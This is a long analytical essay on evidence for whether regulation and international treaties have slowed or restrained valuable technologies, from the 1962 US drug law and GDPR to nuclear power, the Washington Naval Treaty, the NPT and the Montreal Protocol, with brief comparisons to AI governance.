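American drug companies have needed the government's approval for new medicines since 1938, and many other industries have had similar rules for decades. The effects of these rules are hard to interpret. New products can become rarer after a law passes for reasons unrelated to it. A law can also delay products without reducing their number, or make them safer. Most studies count products, because that is easy, and provide much less evidence about safety.

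### New medicines after 1962

Under the 1938 law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the firm deadline for the agency's decisions. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. Frances Kelsey, an FDA officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. But the company that wanted to sell it had already distributed it to nearly 20,000 Americans, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

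Companies introduced about 41 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicts more new drugs when sales of prescriptions and doctors' services have been high, and fewer when many drugs are already available. When he applied it to the years after 1962, the equation predicted 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole difference of 25 to the law.

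Peltzman's equation rested on only 15 yearly figures. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. The equation treats this fall as a temporary dip, so his result depends on a recovery that never happened. Other critics argued that chemists had already made the easy discoveries.

A shortage of discoveries should affect all countries, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of regulation. In 1960 and 1961, American companies launched 1.13 times as many new drugs at home as companies launched in Britain. From 1966 to 1971, the ratio was only 0.52. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) reports that the research cost of each new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States, and estimates that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost. The critics were therefore partly right,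 but regulation still had a large effect.

Regulation also delayed new drugs. Before 1962, clinical testing and approval took about two years on average. By the early 1970s, a new drug needed 8 to 10 years, though that figure may include earlier stages of development. Some of the delay affected only Americans. Two-thirds of the drugs discovered in America and launched in Britain between 1960 and 1962 had gone on sale in the United States first. Of the 28 launched in Britain between 1972 and 1974, only 8 had, and 12 were not yet available to Americans.

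The law probably kept some useful drugs from patients, as well as useless ones. The FDA eventually judged about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. If the law had removed only useless drugs, the number of new drugs would have fallen from 41 a year to about 27, but it fell to 16. This comparison is rough because the FDA's review also covered new versions and combinations of old drugs. Peltzman estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021), a sympathetic review of his work, adds that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before.

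But Peltzman's calculation doesn't count any injuries the law prevented, although Congress passed the law because it feared another thalidomide. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the law slowed innovation than that the law was a mistake.

Part of the delay came from a shortage of FDA reviewers, not from testing. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has had targets for how fast it decides. Mulligan cites research finding that this sped up approvals with very little loss of safety. A government that wants careful testing without unnecessary delay should therefore pay for enough testers.

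The law also favoured large companies. Between 1957 and 1961, 51 firms introduced at least one new drug, but between 1967 and 1971 only 23 did. The four largest firms' share of new-drug sales rose from 24 to 49 percent, while their share of all drug sales hardly changed. Grabowski and Vernon think large international companies could better afford the higher costs, and could test and sell a drug abroad while they waited for the FDA.

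### What happened when the rules got looser

Some of the best evidence on safety comes from medical devices, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. Rogers (2025) compared the two groups in *Regulating the Innovators*. Devices in the strictest class usually need clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average. In the middle class, a company has to show that its device is essentially equivalent to an existing one, which costs about $24 million and delays the sale by ten months.

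When the FDA moved a type of medical device from the strictest regulatory class to the middle one, patents and applications for new devices rose by 140 to 315 percent compared with similar types. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier draft of the study, Fiedler puts the increase at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5.

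Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase significantly, though Fiedler calls these results mixed and somewhat noisy. When the FDA moved lower-risk devices from its middle regulatory class to its least strict one, severe incidents became less common. Rogers suggests that manufacturers took more care because they could no longer defend themselves in court by saying they had followed the FDA's rules. The improvement came mainly from large firms, which fits this explanation because they have more to lose in a lawsuit.

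These devices were already familiar, and doctors and engineers knew how they could fail. Rogers's findings are a good reason to relax the rules for products with a long record, but they provide little evidence about a technology whose first serious failure nobody has seen yet.

### Apps and Europe's privacy law

In May 2018 the European Union began to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that handle the data of people in the EU. Regulators can fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of their annual revenue, whichever is more.

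Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the decline was not limited to apps that few people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any value they placed on their privacy.

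The University of Oxford (2022) published a reply arguing that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it was also deleting apps that broke its privacy rules. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store had no comparable collapse. The loss of a third of the apps is therefore weak evidence against GDPR.

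The fall in new apps is stronger evidence, because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's policy can't have caused it. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app because of GDPR. But the number of new apps had already started falling in 2017, and since GDPR applied almost everywhere, there was no unaffected group of apps to compare. The law probably discouraged many developers, but nobody has shown that it discouraged half of them.

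The apps became less intrusive, as the law intended, although this partly continued an earlier trend. GDPR seems to have reduced the number of apps and somewhat improved privacy.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

A French company with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and meet other requirements that don't apply to smaller firms. Many firms therefore stay just below 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how regulation affects inventions it was not meant to restrain.

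Firms just below the 50-employee threshold were less likely to produce patents than the general pattern would suggest. When demand grew in their export markets, firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow. Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules work like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent.

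The whole effect was on minor improvements. Important inventions, which Aghion and colleagues identified by how often later patents cited them or how new the wording of their own patents was, did not become rarer. A firm that expects a small gain may not think it worth crossing the threshold, but a firm with a great invention will cross it anyway. An ordinary administrative burden would probably have as little effect on companies competing for profits as large as those in AI. The 1962 drug law did much more because it could keep even the most valuable drug off the market.

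### Six technologies that met resistance

Cases in which a government has tried to prevent a technology or keep it out of use are usually too few for statistical analysis. The six cases below differ in how much developers could hope to earn and in what stopped them.

| Technology | Expected reward | Did others abroad continue? | Length of delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Cheap electricity, but limited profits for utilities | Yes, especially France and South Korea | Over 30 years with almost no new projects | Rising costs, partly from regulation, and weak demand |
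| Genetically modified crops in the EU | Billions of dollars a year in seed sales | Yes, mainly in the Americas | 28 years so far | Public opposition, which affected both rules and sales |
| Supersonic airliners | Forecasts of hundreds of sales | Britain, France and the Soviet Union, at a loss | Over 50 years | Weak demand, then the American ban |
| Recombinant DNA | Little in 1974, billions later | Scientists abroad mostly joined the pause | Seven months, then strict rules for several years | Scientists' own decision |
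| Human cloning | Small | No credible case | 29 years since the first cloned sheep became public | Bans, moral disgust and poor technique |
| Editing human embryos for birth | Small so far | One known case, in China | Eight years since the first births became public | Bans, medical risk and a good alternative |

### Nuclear power

American utilities built reactors quickly in the 1960s, but the cost of building them rose steeply from about 1970. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase in cost to safety regulation. Regulators often changed their requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. The worst case was the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Its owner spent about $6 billion on it but gave it up in 1989, before it had ever run commercially, because local officials refused to take part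 in an evacuation plan.

Demand for electricity was also falling short of utilities' expectations. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity use grew about 7 percent a year, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. Growth then fell to less than half that rate, while high interest rates made long projects more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. They had already dropped dozens of projects before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the event that ended nuclear construction.

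France and South Korea regulated their reactors too. The French government responded to the oil crisis by ordering dozens of similar reactors for a single state-owned utility, and France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. South Korea also repeated standard designs with the same builders. In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared reactor costs in seven countries and found that costs had risen much less in France than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea. Unstable rules and one-off designs therefore seem to explain American costs better than regulation as such. However, in 2012 investigators discovered that suppliers to the Korean programme had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

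A slowdown of this kind can outlast its cause. Builders normally learn to work more cheaply with each plant, and AI Impacts argues that regulators and protesters prevented this learning by preventing construction. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia got their licence in 2012 under a simpler procedure, but the builders had little recent experience. They finished in 2024, seven years late, and the cost rose from $14 billion to about $35 billion. France also went a long time without building reactors, and its latest, at Flamanville, was 12 years late.

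State commissions limited the return American utilities could earn, and most of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, so this was not a race for super-profit. AI Impacts estimates that resisting nuclear power causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year in the countries concerned. The rules may well have made each reactor safer while leaving the public worse off, because utilities burned more coal instead.

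### Modified crops in Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. From 1998 to 2004, the EU approved no new ones. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions. Yet approvals for farming remained extremely rare. European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

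European shoppers had a large part in slowing the spread of genetically modified food. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes, and at first it sold well. In 1999, after a public campaign against modified food, supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products. Even if the EU had approved more crops, farmers might have had trouble selling them as food. The same public opposition made politicians reluctant to approve anything, so it's hard to say how much of the effect came from the law.

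The European rules hardly slowed the technology elsewhere. Farmers around the world plant modified crops on about 200 million hectares, and European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported modified soya. European companies moved their work to countries with looser rules. In 2012 Germany's BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, and in 2018 Bayer, also German, paid $63 billion for Monsanto, the American leader in modified seeds. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

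### Supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom that people on the ground hear all along its path. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying that fast over land. The FAA had predicted that airlines would buy 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 of the British and French Concordes entered airline service.

Most of the market disappeared before the ban. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973, about three months before the FAA's rule took effect. Concorde burned too much fuel and carried too few passengers to make money on most routes. The airlines may have expected the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970. But Concorde was allowed to fly supersonically over the Atlantic, and still only British Airways and Air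 France bought it. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for seven months.

The ban did more harm later, because it limited speed instead of noise. A company that designed a quieter supersonic aircraft couldn't have sold it for routes across the United States, so few had a reason to try. In January 2025 the start-up Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and write a noise standard. A noise limit in 1973 might have protected people on the ground just as well while encouraging quieter designs. Supporters of a limit on risk in AI make the same argument.

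### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying such DNA might spread disease. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

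The pause is the best example of researchers slowing down voluntarily before any accident. They gave up little, because it lasted seven months, covered only certain experiments and came before anyone had built a business on the technique. Genentech, the first big company in the field, began in 1976.

Once there was money to be made, the NIH rules slowed university laboratories more than the company with the most to gain. In 1978 Genentech was racing two university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules applied to government-funded research and restricted the use of natural human genes. Genentech was a private company and built its gene from chemicals, so the rules did not cover its work. One of its rivals, a Harvard team, had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory that had the required safety equipment. Genentech made the insulin first. The danger turned out to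 be much smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules from 1979.

### Cloning and editing people

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many governments quickly banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since. The United States has no federal law against it, so moral disgust and poor technique must have helped prevent it. The Scottish team needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb. Cloning has become a business where it is legal and has customers, with owners paying about $50,000 to clone a dead dog.

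Gene editing works much better, and a doctor could in principle use it to correct an inherited disease in an embryo. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that they had become twin girls. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. More than 70 countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has used the annual budget since 2015 to stop the FDA from considering any application to attempt one.

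These rules have redirected gene editing as well as slowed it. Companies have invested in treating living patients, who don't pass the edited genes to their children, and regulators approved the first such treatment in 2023. Demand for edited babies is also limited, because most couples who risk passing on a disease can create several embryos by IVF and choose a healthy one, which is safer.

Some investors now think the ban is worth challenging. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $30 million for research on embryo editing and had looked at countries where it might be legal, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced plans in 2025 to prevent disease by editing embryos. The sums are still tiny compared with those in AI, where Anthropic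 raised about 2,700 times as much as Preventive when it went public.

### Has anyone given up a large prize?

Several researchers have collected cases like these to answer people who say nobody can stop a valuable technology. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, listed several in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. One was vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. In *Paths Untaken*, published the same year, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because abandoned technologies are much less visible than those that were built.

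AI Impacts later studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. One form of geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but researchers began the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

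AI Impacts found the cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking people and searching for likely examples. The list can therefore show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

A more serious objection is that the people who held back usually had little to gain. AI Impacts names this as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases involved a strong temptation. Most people who die of strep A live in poor countries, where a vaccine would earn little. No company could charge the world for a cooler climate, and Pfizer would have sold about as many vaccines a month later. A reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay about regulation and AI, adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year, while the rewards of nuclear power take much longer to arrive. Politicians may therefore find it harder to win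 support for restricting AI. The leading AI developers have lost money, which weakens this argument a little, but their revenue arrived very quickly.

New medicines are the best evidence that the state can restrain a race for profits. A successful drug earns billions of dollars and its patent goes to whoever is first, yet companies still spend years on the trials the law requires. They accept this partly because every competitor has to do the same. A Swiss or Japanese company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, just as an American one does, so the national law binds every company that wants American customers. GDPR similarly applies to foreign app developers who want European users.

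Domestic regulation works only while the profit depends on selling to the public in the country that makes the rule. The EU could keep genetically modified crops out of its own fields, but it couldn't stop American and Brazilian farmers from growing them. A drug company gains very little from a medicine it isn't allowed to sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

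## Have rival states kept agreements to hold a technology back?

Competing states share only the rules they all accept, usually in treaties. Rival states have signed many treaties to limit weapons and a few to limit dangerous chemicals. Some states kept their promises for decades, while others cheated on a large scale from the start.

### The security dilemma

A country that fears attack buys weapons to defend itself. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it buys weapons too. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look like weapons for defence.

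The dilemma can arise even if neither country wants a war. Suppose each country values the outcome at 4 if both hold back and at 2 if both arm. A country that arms alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the neighbour will hold back, holding back is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. A peaceful country that thinks its neighbour is 60 percent likely to hold back will therefore arm. Unlike the hockey teams, it arms only because it is unsure what the other side will do, so reliable information could end the race.

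### What inspectors must see, and what they must not

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states seldom agree to limit arms, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

In their model, a state that has promised not to arm can start a secret programme at a cost of k per period. The programme succeeds in any period with probability λ, which improves the state's position by G compared with being caught. If it doesn't succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. Either success or detection ends the agreement, so the cheat loses its reward for complying. That reward can be at most S, the total gain from having an agreement. If the periods are short enough to ignore interest, an agreement is possible when

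[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the state's expected gain from cheating for one period, and the left side is its expected loss. Suppose success is worth $100 billion, the agreement is worth $30 billion, and a secret programme costs $1 billion a year. If the programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year, its rival needs a 22 percent chance of detecting it to deter cheating. The required chance of detection rises to 54 percent if the chance of success is 20 percent, and to 95 percent if it is 30 percent. Weapons that take a long time to build are therefore much easier to limit.

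If spies and satellites can't provide enough information, inspectors have to visit. But an inspector who looks for banned weapons also learns where the permitted ones are and how well soldiers guard them. Inspections that reveal too much may tempt the other side to attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it finds. An agreement is possible only if inspections can reveal cheating without exposing too much else.

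Coe and Vaynman give Iraq as an example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for hiding weapons also ran his bodyguard. Inspections could therefore have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown and had placed CIA agents among earlier inspectors.

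Better inspection methods can sometimes let rival states check an agreement without exposing their secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. The two sides then agreed to more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could tell whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Under the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile.

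The change of Soviet leader in 1985 helped too. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in one country can make arms control possible, because its rival becomes less sure what to expect and may risk an agreement.

### Easy promises

States keep most of their treaties, but this may only mean that they avoid difficult ones. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare these states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

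The more a treaty requires states to change their behavior, the stronger its penalties must be. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. But even the threat of ending the agreement permanently can't deter cheating on a cut of more than 37 percent, because as cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying.

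A treaty may still be useful to a government that already means to comply, because the government may later be tempted to change its mind. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, make this point about an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad. Simmons had estimated that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein tried to correct for willing countries being more likely to sign, and got 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins dispute the correction, but even the lower figure is a substantial effect.

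All parties may also want a limit that none would adopt alone, as the hockey players did. A treaty can therefore change what they do even when it gives them all what they wanted.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new fleets of battleships that they could hardly afford. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget. In February 1922 the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total weight of each country's battleships.

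| | Battleship tonnage allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building battleships for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers read its diplomats' telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60. Japan accepted 60 percent, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

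The treaty had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the failure to limit armies and air forces between the wars. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so a limit would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had left.

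Some states still cheated. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons each, although the treaty allowed 33,000. Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced weight by a fifth. Downs and colleagues quote the historian Robert Kaufman, who wrote that Japan broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely" and that the United States missed most of the violations. They also list the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it in 1937, after it had left the treaty. Before then, the known violations were mostly somewhat overweight ships, and no state secretly built an extra fleet of battleships.

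The navies put much of their effort into ships that the Washington treaty restricted less. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the signatories began a new race to build cruisers close to that weight. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. The Washington treaty also let countries turn unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Japan converted two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and used both to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941.

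Japanese nationalists hated the lower ratio, and their influence grew after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The treaty prevented a battleship race for 14 years because all three leading navies wanted to avoid one, but it couldn't restrain a government that had decided to expand by force.

### Testing nuclear weapons

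By the late 1950s, nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban. Instruments could detect explosions in the open air from far away but couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, rather than scientific findings.

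The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It left out underground tests because the two countries couldn't agree on the number of on-site inspections, and they then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of weapons. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

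A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, after two decades of scientific work on how to detect them. It has never come into force because several countries, including the United States, have not ratified it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so the treaty mostly recorded a decision that the two largest nuclear powers had already made.

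### Stopping the spread of the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Most other countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They let inspectors check that they aren't diverting uranium or plutonium from power stations, and in exchange they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament.

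India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, secretly separated plutonium, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, North Korea is the only country to have left, and no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, though Iraq and Libya tried. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined in 1991.

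It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to the treaty. Suppose 80 countries don't want the bomb and 20 do. If only the 80 sign, no member will build a bomb even if the treaty has no effect. Sweden, for example, had largely decided against a bomb by the time it signed. South Korea, by contrast, had started a secret weapons programme, and ratified in 1975 under pressure from the United States and Canada. The treaty gave the two countries something specific to demand, but their leverage came from being able to withhold nuclear technology that South Korea wanted.

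Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two explanations in 2016 by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. But governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so no researcher can match countries perfectly. Of 13 earlier studies, six linked membership with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The treaty probably restrained some countries, though by much less than its number of members would suggest.

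### Limits on the largest arsenals

The countries that already had nuclear weapons were slow to give any up. The world had about 39,000 warheads in 1968, 70,000 in 1986 and 12,000 in 2026.

The early treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did little to prevent the growth of their nuclear arsenals. The first, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but allowed each missile to carry more warheads. Downs and colleagues note that a 1979 treaty let the total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, about as much as both sides were planning anyway. Satellites made these agreements possible by letting each side count the other's missile silos.

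The large cuts came as the Cold War ended. A treaty signed in 1991 reduced long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 percent. The treaty may not have caused all of that reduction, because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, and nobody knows how many weapons its successors would have kept without a treaty. Treaties did at least let each side check what the other was removing.

New START, the last of these agreements, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Both mostly kept to it even while relations collapsed. Russia stopped sharing information in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. According to an American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024.

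In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The next day an American official, quoted by RFE/RL, called a treaty "with only one nuclear power" inappropriate. China, which was never part of the agreement, has been expanding its arsenal quickly, and a limit that suits two rivals may not suit either of them once a third catches up.

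### The biological weapons that nobody could count

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of germs and toxins as weapons. For the United States, the treaty formalised a decision it had made alone in 1969, when President Nixon ended its biological weapons programme. His advisers doubted that such weapons were much use to a country with nuclear bombs, and worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make them.

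The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research, eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and the wider programme prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies learned the size of the programme only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

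The convention had no inspections, and satellites are little help because, as Daley observes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, partly because companies and military laboratories wanted to protect their secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, the chance of detection was close to zero. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, an example of the security dilemma.

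Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because chemical factories also have many civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. But inspection doesn't guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine.

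### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful agreement was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals are cheap and don't burn, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators and other cooling systems, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The protocol required rich countries to halve their consumption by 1998. Later amendments ended nearly all production in those countries by 1996 and extended the ban to poorer countries, which got more time and financial help.

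DuPont, the American company that led the CFC market, had resisted limits on CFCs for years. It had identified a leading substitute by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, but the substitute cost more than CFCs, so hardly anyone would have bought it while CFCs were legal. In 1986, a year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont came out in favour of international limits. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time the Montreal Protocol was signed.

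Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont a more profitable market just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. The company also faced the threat of an American law that would have bound it but not its European competitors. A treaty would hold them all to the same rule, and DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs to everyone.

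Profit wasn't DuPont's only reason for giving up CFCs. In March 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the company wrote that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", a statement quoted in *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. If it had cared only about selling substitutes, it would have had no reason to wait for the panel.

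Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties, because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. But companies that expect a ban start to replace the product early, so the negotiations may have caused some of those cuts. Simmons and Hopkins make the same argument about countries that begin to comply before they join. Downs and colleagues' claim also fits the modest commitments made in 1987 better than the total ban that followed. Substitutes for many uses weren't ready in 1987, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them.

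Cheating on the ban is hard to hide for long. In 2018 scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the chemical to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell within about a year. From the start, members could refuse to buy CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, so a country gained little by staying out.

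### What made agreements last

| Agreement | Who mattered most | Could rivals see cheating? | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Three large navies | Yes, except small excesses | Small until Japan chose to expand | Largely kept for 14 years |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Three nuclear powers | Yes | Small, since underground tests were legal | Kept, but testing continued underground |
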